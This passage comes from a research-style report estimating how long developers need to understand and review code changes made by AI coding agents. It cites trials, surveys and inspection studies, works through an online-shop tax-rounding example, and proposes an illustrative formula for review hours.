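METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 per cent for the original developers and 4 per cent for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the original developers, and from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the new ones.

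METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much. The update doesn't break the time down by activity, so it gives no newer figure than the 9 per cent for reviewing.

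Agents' transcripts are another possible source of data on developers' time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who worked with Anthropic's agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time people actually spent gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The figures don't show how people divided their remaining time between prompting, waiting and reading.

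The amount of new code has grown so much that the shares of time from early 2025 may no longer hold. METR researcher Kwa (2026) discusses Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Reading every line at the old speed would take eight times as long, so people must be spending much more time reading, reading faster, having AI read some of the code, or leaving some of it unread.

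### Two years of logs from 800 developers

The largest of these datasets comes from JetBrains, a company that makes IDEs. *Evolving with AI* analysed about 152 million events from 800 of its users between October 2022 and October 2024. Half of them used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024 onwards, and the other half never used it. The study counted certain actions for each developer each month and estimated how fast the counts were rising or falling:

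| Action | Change per month, AI users | Change per month, non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Pastes from outside the IDE | +1 | +0.4 |
| Starting the debugger | No clear trend | −0.46 |
| Returning to the IDE from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

After two years, AI users were typing about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start, and non-users about 1,700 more. AI users made about 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters, compared with 10 for non-users. This is consistent with people discarding a lot of what an AI suggests, but a deletion can also be a backspace to correct a typing mistake.

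The last row is the study's measure of context switching. AI users ended up returning to the IDE about 150 more times a month, or about seven more times per working day, while non-users returned about 175 fewer times a month. The developers may have been leaving to use a chatbot in a browser, but returning from reading email would count the same. The measure also doesn't show how long they were away. In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI, about half noticed no change in how often they switched, and the rest were split almost evenly between switching more and switching less.

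AI may not have caused these differences. Developers chose whether to use the assistant, and those who did were already more active in the IDE. Some of the "non-users" may have been using ChatGPT or Copilot, which the study couldn't detect.

The study doesn't show what share of their time developers spend understanding code, because it counts actions and not the time between them. If a developer reads an AI-generated function for ten minutes and changes nothing, none of that time appears in the table. The data also ends in 2024, when AI assistants mostly completed lines of code and answered questions in a chat window.

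### What agent users understood of their own code

Time spent is only a proxy for understanding, which a more recent experiment measured directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited the code directly and showed them its changes for approval. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

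The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then took a surprise quiz of 12 questions about their own code, during which they could see only the snippets in the questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
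| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The averages across the four types are about 67 and 84 per cent. The largest gap is in recognising one's own code, where guessing would give 50 per cent. People unsurprisingly remember the wording of code better if they wrote it, but a reviewer doesn't need to remember it, so this type is less relevant to review. Without it, the gap between the averages shrinks from about 17 points to 11.

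The third row is better evidence of a problem. Although the students could see the snippet, the agent users were much worse at saying what it was for. But they were just as good at predicting the effect of a change, which is close to what a reviewer does. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

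The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, this time all with the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, though the estimate is imprecise, ranging from 16 points worse to 24 points better for agent users. The researchers estimate that agent users benefited from starting with a more complete game and lost about as much from understanding it less. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main comparison, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how well students understood the code.

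How the students reviewed the agent's changes seems to have affected their scores. The seven who at some point approved changes file by file scored 78 per cent on the questions, while the six who at some point let changes through by sending another prompt scored 62 per cent. Even the more careful group scored below the chatbot users' average. However, these groups are tiny, and the careful students already knew more about web programming.

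A working program was a poor sign that the student understood it. With an agent, students who knew little about web programming and students who knew a lot produced equally good games, but the less knowledgeable students did worse on the questions. Some students said they felt no need to read the changes because they could see that the website worked.

The experiment is a limited guide to professional review. The participants were students working for course credit on one small program that started almost empty, with a model that is now old. Agent users also finished sooner, so they may have understood less partly because they spent less time with the code. The students only had to make a working game, whereas professional reviewers usually know that their job is to understand the change.

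### Whether any new figure compares with 58 per cent

None of these studies gives a figure comparable to the 58 per cent. The METR recordings come closest, because they separate reading existing code from reviewing AI output and from waiting. But they cover only chosen programming tasks, not all computer work, and the rule for counting short pauses is different. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by relabelling the recordings with the one-second rule and checking how much of the resulting "comprehension" was really waiting.

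Newer usage data covers far more people but measures other things. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using the tool. Xia and colleagues recorded roughly the same amount of computer work per week, but users may not be paying attention to the agent throughout a session. Anthropic also found that the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. However, Anthropic counted sessions rather than time, and the agent may have done most of the debugging in many of them.

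*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. By May 2026, review time for pull requests had grown several times faster than individual developers' output. That suggests review is becoming a bottleneck, but a pull request can spend days in review while people spend only minutes reading it.

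## What a reviewer must understand in code they have never read

To judge a change in unfamiliar code, a reviewer has to find out why someone wanted it, what else depends on the lines it touches, and whether its tests check the right behaviour. A colleague who wrote the change by hand can usually answer these questions, but someone who submits a coding agent's change may not know the answers, so the reviewer has to work them out. Developers say they review unfamiliar files more slowly and less deeply. Many say that AI tools speed up their reviews, but there is little evidence that the tools help them understand the code correctly.

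Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft as they reviewed code, and surveyed 873 programmers. They hadn't planned to ask about understanding code, but it came up more clearly in the interviews than any other difficulty. Complaints about lack of time were also usually due to how hard the code was to understand. One tester said understanding the code takes up most of the time in a review.

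Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers think aloud as they worked through 25 real changes. They describe the reviewers' understanding using Stanley Letovsky's 1987 model, in which someone fully understands a program when they know what it is supposed to do, what the code does, and which parts of the code serve which purpose. A diff shows part of what the code does and very little about its purpose. The reviewers also compared changes with the solution they had expected, and sometimes with their ideal one, but someone new to the code has much less to compare a change with.

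### A penny too much

Suppose an online shop shows a customer a total of £1.50 and then charges £1.51. The customer has bought three items at 42p each, with 20 per cent tax on top. The basket page rounds the tax on each item from 8.4p to 8p, which makes 24p in all. The checkout rounds only the total tax, from 25.2p to 25p.

A developer passes the complaint to a coding agent. The agent changes the checkout function, `order_total`, to round the tax on each item, as the basket does. It adds a test that the two totals match and edits an old test to expect £1.50 instead of £1.51. The pull request description explains all of this accurately and every test passes, but the reviewer has never seen the shop's code.

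### Finding out what the change is for

The customer complained that the totals differ, but the complaint doesn't show which total is right. If the shop's accountants want tax rounded once per order, the checkout was correct and the agent should have changed the basket. A developer who had worked on payments would probably know this rule. The reviewer has to suspect that such a rule exists, then find someone who knows it.

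Reviewers usually start with the purpose of a change. In 23 of the 25 reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed, the reviewer began by gathering background. They used the title and description in 21 reviews, the issue tracker in 11 and the discussion below the pull request in 10. In five, they also had to look up other pull requests. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites research which found that reviewers most need to know the reason for a change, and that they learn it mainly from the description.

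Reviewers who know the code rely less on the author's description of the change. Bacchelli and Bird found that people who owned a file often skipped the description and went straight to the code, while others needed it to understand what had changed and why. When the description didn't explain this, they often asked the author. Reviewers talked to the author in person 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

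That works only if the author knows the answer. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company. They don't name the company, but it is evidently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. The survey ran in July and August 2026, so it describes recent tools. It asked how often reviewers met certain problems, and whether they met them more or less often than before people used AI to write code:

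| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer spent extra time understanding a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
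| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The code duplicated something that already existed | 27% | 39% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Reviewers report spending extra time on poorly explained changes more often but, surprisingly, report less often that a description lacks context. AI tools may have made descriptions longer and more complete without making them answer the reviewer's main question. Several interviewees said that AI-written descriptions often leave out why someone made the change. The description in the shop example has this fault because it explains the new rounding correctly but doesn't mention that nobody checked which rounding the shop wants.

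A newer problem is that some authors can't answer questions about their code. One interviewee recalled asking why a piece of code was there and being told that the AI had written it and the author had left it in. In the survey, 44 per cent of respondents agreed that developers now discuss designs with reviewers less before writing the code, and 20 per cent disagreed. (The article's text gives 56 and 15 per cent, but those figures are for another question.) Half of the reviewers that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues watched had stressed the value of these early discussions, because a reviewer who has already agreed to a solution only has to check that the code matches it.

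The survey has limits. About 9 per cent of those invited took part, and only about 240 to 320 people answered each question about change over time. They compared today's reviews with their memory of reviews some years ago.

### Reading the diff

The changed lines are the easiest part of the shop example to understand. The reviewer can read `order_total`, redo the sum and confirm that it now gives £1.50. Someone who had worked on the shop's code for years would do this only a little faster.

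Familiarity with the code probably matters more when a change is large. The reviewers in the 2025 study mostly read changes of up to about 176 lines from top to bottom. With larger changes, some reviewed the easy parts first. Others started with the core of the change and traced its effects, or split the change into chunks, such as individual commits. To do any of this well, a reviewer has to tell which parts are routine and which are risky, and someone new to the code has little basis for judging that.

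*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. They accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Telling them whether a person or an AI had written the code had no detectable effect, so labelling code as AI-written may not make reviewers more careful.

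### Finding the code that the diff leaves out

Two files outside the diff also call `order_total`. The shop's refund code uses it to recalculate the total instead of looking up what the customer paid, so a customer who paid £1.51 last week and returns the order today will get £1.50 back. The monthly tax report uses it too, so last month's figures will also change.

A developer who changed the function by hand might have searched for its callers first, or might have written the refund code and remembered how it works. They could also have missed the problem, but a reviewer can ask a colleague whether they checked, and a yes from someone who knows the code is some evidence that the change is safe. For the agent's pull request, the reviewer has to search for the callers, open each one and learn enough about refunds to see the problem.

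Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues studied 900 code review discussions that began with a reviewer's question, taken from three large open-source projects (*Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, 2018). They sorted the questions into seven kinds of information that reviewers need. The two most prominent were whether an alternative solution would work and whether the reviewer had understood the code correctly. Another was where other code uses the functions and variables in a change.

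One of their examples shows how a diff can mislead a careful reader. A new test fetched a security key from a server. The reviewer pointed out that if the server had no key, every test that relied on it would crash. The author replied that the diff called a function, defined elsewhere, that already creates default keys when there are none, and agreed to add a clear error message in case that failed too.

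The median reply time for such questions varied with the kind of question and was as long as seven hours. A coding agent can answer much sooner, but a reviewer who doesn't know the code can't easily tell whether the answer is right.

Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers mention code outside the diff. Farrag used a program to search 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing files, functions and other items in the project that the pull request didn't touch. Such names appeared in 6.5 per cent of the comments. In one case, an agent had changed `swapParent.ts`, and the reviewer's whole comment was an instruction to use an existing function from another file.

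The true share is probably higher. From a check of 600 comments, Farrag estimated that about 18 per cent of the program's matches on agents' pull requests were wrong, but that it missed about 41 per cent of the real references. Correcting for both errors gives a share of roughly 9 per cent.

The corrected figure still doesn't measure how often reviewers need to look outside the diff. A reviewer may open the refund code, find nothing wrong and not mention it, or may never think of refunds at all. Farrag also expected project members to point to existing code more often than outsiders, but found no such difference. This is weak evidence against the value of familiarity, because GitHub's membership records don't reliably show who knows a particular file.

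Reviewers report that agents miss this kind of context. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners what makes AI-written changes harder to approve, and 158 of those who answered described them as harder. The most common reason, given by 64 of them, was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project, such as its business rules, past decisions and existing components. In an interview with Newman and colleagues, one developer described an AI-written fix to an email program. It solved the reported problem but broke how nearly everyone views their mail, and the team noticed only after merging it.

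### Judging the tests

The agent's new test checks that the basket and the checkout show the same total. It passes, but it would also pass if both totals were wrong by the same amount. The old test is more informative because somebody wrote down £1.51 as the correct total, perhaps because of the accountants' rule or perhaps by copying whatever the program printed. A long-standing member of the team might remember which, but the reviewer would have to search the file's history for the commit that added the test and hope that its message gives a reason.

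Tests help a newcomer when they show what the author was trying to do. Two of the ten reviewers in the 2025 study sometimes read them first for this reason. But an agent's tests can be based on the same misunderstanding of the task as its code, so they can pass even when the code is wrong. Reviewers may also give tests too little attention, since the same study lists them among the code that reviewers considered easy to review.

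Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers rely less on tests to approve a change when AI wrote it. For changes written by people, 41 per cent said that tests of the risky behaviour most often convince them to approve, compared with 24 per cent for AI-written changes. The share who most often need to reason through all the critical cases themselves was 29 per cent for changes written by people and 55 per cent for AI-written ones. But when checking complicated logic, more reviewers run or inspect tests for AI-written changes (65 per cent) than for changes written by people (52 per cent).

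Reasoning through the critical cases is a sensible standard, but it is hardest for reviewers who know the code least. A refund on an old order is a critical case for `order_total`, but a reviewer can think of it only if they know that refunds use the function. Running the shop has the same limitation, because the reviewer could buy three items, see a charge of £1.50 and conclude that the fix works without trying a refund.

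### Deciding with partial understanding

A reviewer who has read the changed lines and seen the tests pass could approve the change, ask who chose to round per item, or withhold approval until someone answers that question. Approving it would be a mistake here, but nothing in the pull request shows that.

Even experts don't always try to understand everything in a change. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues saw reviewers limit their work in three ways. Some concentrated on one aspect, such as their own area of expertise. Some reviewed only part of the change, in one case because the whole was "impossible to fit" into the reviewer's head. Others settled for a superficial understanding and relied on other assurances, such as passing tests or another reviewer's knowledge. One of them said they trust the automated tests if a pull request is "really really big".

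The study doesn't report how many of the 25 reviews were full and how many were limited. The nearest available figure comes from Newman and colleagues' survey, where 35 per cent said that at least half the time they review less thoroughly than they want to. But whether reviewers are satisfied with their thoroughness doesn't show whether they understood the change.

Partial understanding can be reasonable when review takes several rounds. Only five of the 25 reviews ended in approval, and one reviewer said a question could wait as long as they had the answer before approving. It is also reasonable when someone else understands the parts the reviewer skipped. The author of a change written by hand usually does, but there may be no such person for an agent's change, especially since people who build software with an agent can understand less of their own code, as the experiment with computer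 science students found.

Reviewers say they are stricter in this situation. Rahman and colleagues asked what people do when part of a change is probably fine but they can't verify it in time:

| Response | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence | 45% | 29% |
| Approve and note the uncertainty | 20% | 5% |
| Refuse to approve until someone resolves it | 19% | 44% |
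| Ask another reviewer | 11% | 17% |

These are statements about what people typically do, and a reviewer with a long queue may be less strict in practice. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) mention two studies of actual pull requests in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which draws on the same survey. In one, reviewers did 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for code written by people, which is consistent with greater strictness. In the other, many AI-generated pull requests received no review.

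### How reviewers' priorities change

The same 239 practitioners ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each, from 1 for the most to 8 for the least. They did this once for changes written by people and once for changes written mainly by AI. The average ranks were:

| Activity | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the intent from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
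| Reasoning about complicated logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Inspecting the surrounding code | 3.86 | 3.42 |
| Checking tests of risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
| Running the code | 5.98 | 4.91 |
| Coordinating with others | 6.12 | 5.74 |

Understanding the intent from the description falls from first to fourth, while running the code rises from seventh to fifth. Inspecting the surrounding code keeps its place but gets a higher average rank. Because the rankings are relative, an activity can fall even if the time spent on it stays the same or grows.

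In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56 per cent said they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15 per cent disagreed. This suggests that reviewers care no less about the purpose of AI-written changes. It is consistent with the earlier result if reviewers no longer trust the description to tell them the purpose and look for it elsewhere.

The results on design are harder to reconcile. Rahman and colleagues' respondents ranked design lower for AI-written changes, but 71 per cent of Newman and colleagues' respondents said their reviews have shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. The first question compared two kinds of change, while the second compared current reviews with past ones. Reviewers at the large company may also have better tools for catching small errors, which would leave them more time for design.

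Both patterns give a reviewer who is new to the code more to learn. Inspecting the surrounding code, running the program and judging the design all require much more knowledge of the system than reading a description by a trustworthy author.

### What unfamiliarity does to the quality of a review

In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91 per cent of the 873 programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review. One explained that a small change in unfamiliar code often requires reading "much more code than that being reviewed". 82 per cent said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as more detailed and more likely to reveal subtle defects. They said that reviewers who don't know the files tend to comment on names and style.

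Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 review comments and found that 29 per cent suggested improvements such as clearer code, while only 14 per cent were about defects, most of them small logical errors. Yet finding defects was the programmers' main reason for doing reviews, and they thought it required more understanding than any other goal. Bacchelli and Bird conclude that reviewers find few serious defects largely because they don't understand the changes well enough. This is plausible, but their data can't rule out that most of the changes had few serious defects.

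Other studies used review records instead of opinions. According to Farrag's summary, Bosu and colleagues (2015) found that a reviewer's comments are more often useful as their first year goes on, and less often useful when a change touches more files. Thongtanunam and colleagues (2016) found that many developers review modules they have never worked on. Modules tended to have more defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them.

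Both results have other possible explanations. A reviewer in their first year is learning the company's tools and standards as well as its code, and a module that few people know may be unusually complicated, which would cause defects no matter who reviewed it. The studies support the view that unfamiliarity with the code makes reviews worse, but they don't show how many more defects a particular reviewer will miss because of it.

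People can gain the necessary knowledge by reviewing code as well as by writing it. Pascarella and colleagues cite another finding by Thongtanunam and colleagues, that expertise from reviewing code can reverse the relationship between expertise from writing it and defects. For example, one of the ten reviewers in the 2025 study checks every change to her project, and she went through a colleague's code and commented on it almost without stopping. But she said that a completely new kind of change could still take her an hour.

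AI may be making this knowledge harder to acquire and keep. A developer told Newman and colleagues that there are now so many changes that people no longer have time to read the code and learn from it. The survey was inconclusive on this point, with 43 per cent saying that review has become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the codebase and 38 per cent disagreeing. If the developer is right, some reviewers who know the code today will gradually become unfamiliar with it, even if they stay on the project.

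### Whether AI can explain the code instead

A reviewer can partly make up for not knowing the code by asking an AI system about it. The system could list every function that calls `order_total`, explain how refunds work and point out that they recalculate old totals. The reviewer could then open the refund code and check this in a few minutes, which is much easier than discovering it alone.

Many reviewers already work this way. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent had used AI for reviewing. Among those asked what they used it for, 79 per cent said that it helped them understand changes. Interviewees relied on it more when a change was large or in an unfamiliar part of the code. Most respondents also thought that it improved their reviews:

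| Effect of AI on the respondent's reviews | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 78% | 4% |
| Speed | 68% | 11% |

Developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of changes than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.16). Those who used it more often didn't report less difficulty.

This result shows that widespread use of AI for reviewing hasn't removed the pressure on reviewers at a company where nearly everyone has access to it. It doesn't show that AI fails to help. Newman and colleagues suggest that people turn to AI because they have too many reviews, which would produce the same correlation even if AI saved each of them time. Keeping up with a review queue is also different from understanding the changes in it.

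The favourable opinions about speed and quality are also weak evidence. Developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Quality is even harder for reviewers to judge, because they learn about the defects they missed only if someone finds them later.

An AI explanation with no errors can help a reviewer read a change faster and still leave them misunderstanding it. For example, a reviewer might ask for a summary of the pull request and learn that the checkout now rounds tax the same way as the basket, so customers will pay the price they see. That summary is true, takes ten seconds to read, and makes approval more likely. But the accountants' rule isn't written down anywhere in the codebase, so an AI system that reads only the code can't detect that the change breaks it.

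About a third of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said that, at least half the time, AI review comments are wrong because the AI lacks knowledge that nobody has written down. More than half said that AI comments miss important issues at least half the time, and 35 per cent said that the comments are inaccurate that often. One interviewee had seen comments that made no sense but sounded reasonable enough for people to change the code and introduce new problems. Someone who knows the code has a good chance of recognising such a comment, but a reviewer new to the code may not. Forty-six per cent of respondents worry at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they relied on AI.

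Controlled experiments would be better evidence than surveys, but the available ones don't test explanations directly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more minor issues but no more serious ones. This suggests that AI can draw attention to problems that are easy to find, but it doesn't show whether asking good questions about unfamiliar code would help a reviewer understand it better.

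Researchers could separate speed from understanding by giving reviewers a change like the one in the shop, with a fault visible only in another file. Half of the reviewers would have an AI system to explain the code. The researchers would record how long each review took and whether the reviewer found the fault, then ask the reviewer what the change does to refunds. If the reviewers with AI finished sooner but gave no better answers, the explanations would have improved only their speed.

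Some of the missing knowledge has to come from people. Newman and colleagues asked which practices, apart from using AI, help most with reviewing. Respondents most often chose having authors review their own changes first (27 per cent put it in their top two), followed by giving reviewers more information about the author's intent and decisions (26 per cent) and documenting unwritten knowledge about the codebase (19 per cent). In the shop, one sentence in the project's documentation about how to round tax could have stopped the agent from changing the wrong function. If the agent had missed it, the reviewer could still have found it without knowing whom to ask.

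## From a share of time to hours of review

The share of time developers spend on comprehension doesn't show how many hours a review will take. Suppose a developer spends 5.8 hours of a ten-hour task understanding the system. If an agent takes over the other 4.2 hours of work and the developer still has to understand as much of the system as before, comprehension rises from 58 to 100 per cent of their time but still takes 5.8 hours.

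An estimate of review hours also depends on the length of the task, the size of the change and how much the reviewer has to learn. For a task that would have taken a person eight hours, plausible values for these factors give roughly three to nine hours to review an agent's version. Open-source projects often merge agents' changes sooner than that, perhaps because the changes are easy or because nobody reads them closely.

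### A formula for review hours

The following formula is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the studies:

**review hours = k × s × T + L ÷ p + v**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Hours a person would need to do the task by hand | 8 |
| s | Comprehension share of those hours | 0.58 |
| k | Understanding the reviewer needs, relative to the author's | 0.5, 1 or 1.5 |
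| L | Changed lines | 300 |
| p | Changed lines the reviewer reads per hour | 200 |
| v | Hours spent running the program and its tests | 0.5 |

Multiplying s by T gives the hours that someone doing the task by hand would spend on understanding the code. The reviewer needs the same number of hours if k is 1 and half as many if k is 0.5.

Reading the changed lines takes extra time. Someone who writes 300 lines already knows what each line is for. When an agent writes them, both the reviewer and the person who asked for the change have to work that out by reading.

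T and s have to refer to the same kind of hours. The 58 per cent from Xia and colleagues is a share of recorded computer time. Their developers had about four hours of it a day, so the eight-hour task would take them about two working days. The 58 per cent is also an average, and the share for a single task can be very different.

The formula may count some work twice. A reviewer who looks up a function because a changed line calls it is reading the change and learning about the system at the same time. Part of the 58 per cent also went on work that a reviewer might skip, such as searching the web for how to connect to a database, and skipping it would lower k.

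### An eight-hour task

With a share of 58 per cent, the author would spend 4.64 hours on understanding. A reviewer who needs half as much spends 2.32 hours on understanding, 1.5 hours reading the 300 lines and half an hour running checks, for a total of about 4.3 hours. The table gives the hours for other values of k and for the two other shares that the data from Xia and colleagues support.

| k | 20% (comprehension in the IDE) | 58% (all comprehension) | 82% (with navigation) |
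|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| **k at which review takes 8 hours** | **3.8** | **1.3** | **0.9** |

Reviewing the change takes longer than doing the task by hand once k passes 1.3 with the 58 per cent share, or 3.8 with the 20 per cent share. The choice of share therefore matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to delegate the task.

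The last column probably overstates review time. Its 82 per cent share includes navigation as part of understanding, but a diff shows reviewers the changed lines, so they have less searching to do than the author had. An estimate that uses this share should therefore also use a lower k.

Eight hours is the right comparison for a developer who could do the task themselves and would be the only person to check the agent's work. Many teams also review handwritten changes. If a colleague's review takes 4.3 hours, the handwritten change takes 12.3 hours in total. With the 58 per cent share, one person's review of the agent's change takes longer than that only if k is above 2.2. If the person who ran the agent checks the change and a colleague then reviews it, the team spends time on two reviews.

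None of these totals include writing the prompt or asking the agent for corrections.

### The most time an agent can save

Suppose that an agent does everything except the understanding, that the person needs as much understanding as before, and that reading the change and running checks take no time. The task then takes the person s × T hours instead of T, so the largest possible gain is 1 ÷ s:

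| Comprehension share | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 times as fast |
| 58% | 1.7 times as fast |
| 82% | 1.2 times as fast |

A faster agent can't raise these limits, since the calculation already assumes that the agent's work takes none of the person's time. Amdahl's law uses the same reasoning to find the most a program can speed up when only part of it gets faster.

In practice the gain is smaller, because the reviewer has to read the change and run checks. In the eight-hour example, with a 58 per cent share and k = 1, the person finishes 1.2 times as fast instead of 1.7 times.

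The limits rise if the reviewer needs less understanding than the author. With a 58 per cent share and k at 0.5, the largest possible gain is 3.4 times. That gain could come from an AI explanation that helps the reviewer learn faster or from a reviewer approving the change without understanding it, and the formula gives the same result in both cases.

### How fast people read code

The reading pace of 200 lines an hour comes from work on formal inspections, in which trained reviewers go through code with a checklist and record every defect. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) applies the lessons of code inspection to spreadsheets. It advises inspectors, as a general rule, to spend no more than two hours on a piece of code. Since a typical module has 200 to 400 lines, it concludes that they should read 100 to 200 lines an hour.

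It also collects older measurements of what happens when inspectors read faster. The first two columns below are from a 1991 study by Russell, and the other two apply his results to a 300-line change:

| Lines per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Time for 300 lines | Errors found in 300 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 2 hours | 11 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 40 minutes | 4.5 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 24 minutes | 2.4 |

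Slow readers find about as many errors per hour as fast readers do, between about 5.6 and 6.8, and they miss fewer of the errors in each file.

Even 200 lines an hour may be too fast. In a study by Basili and Perricone, also cited in the spreadsheet paper, inspectors found errors in 1.6 per cent of lines when they reviewed 50 lines an hour, but in only 0.6 per cent at 200 lines an hour.

More recent data from one organisation show a similar pattern. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that colleagues who reviewed code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68 per cent of the defects, while developers who reviewed their own code at more than 700 lines an hour found 14 per cent. Pace isn't the only possible reason for the difference, because people may overlook mistakes in their own code however slowly they read it.

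Some inspectors read much faster than the rule recommends. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), they covered about 630 lines an hour and still found a reasonable number of defects. But the line count includes blank lines and comments, and their checklists directed them to particular parts of the code.

The 300-line change takes less than half an hour to read at 630 lines an hour and three hours at 100 lines an hour. With a 58 per cent share and k at 1, the total for the eight-hour task ranges from 5.6 to 8.1 hours. Changing k affects the total more, but the reading rate alone can determine whether delegating the task saves any time.

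These paces come from inspections of code that people wrote, and the time may include learning the surrounding system. If it does, adding separate time for understanding makes the estimate too high.

A change of 300 lines is also fairly large for an agent. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that half of the agents' pull requests they studied changed fewer than about 124 lines, and a quarter changed more than 324. At 200 lines an hour, 124 lines take about 37 minutes to read.

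### Tasks that would take a person 27 hours

Agents can now complete tasks that take people much longer than eight hours. METR measures their progress with the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

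If a reviewer had to understand as much as a person doing a 27-hour task, they would need 15.7 hours for this if understanding takes 58 per cent of the task, or 5.4 hours if it takes 20 per cent. Reading the changed lines and running checks would take more time. Doubling the length of the task also doubles the time for understanding, so the largest possible gain at 58 per cent is still 1.7 times.

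The 27 hours is itself uncertain, because people differ in how long they take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide time horizons by 2.3. If the same factor applies to the newest models, the 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62, and the 15.7 hours of understanding could be from 7 to 36.

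An agent's success rate on a task is a poor guide to how long its work will take to review. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Yet the formula gives the longest of these tasks 15 times as much understanding time as the shortest.

The estimate of 15.7 hours could be far too high for METR's checkable tasks. If a program can test whether an answer is right, a person may not need to understand how the agent reached it. For example, someone who asks for a faster way to sort a list can time the new code and compare its output with the old code's. When the check covers everything that matters, k can be close to zero.

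Checks of ordinary software rarely cover that much. In the online shop example, every test passed and the refunds were still wrong. Other work has no automatic check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The staff had to judge each design themselves.

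A missing automatic check matters more near the limit of what an agent can do, because an agent fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. Without a check to reject the failures, a reviewer has to study each attempt to learn whether it worked. A second attempt at the same task should take less time to review, because the reviewer already knows the relevant part of the system and mainly has to read the new lines and run the checks again.

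### How long reviews take in practice

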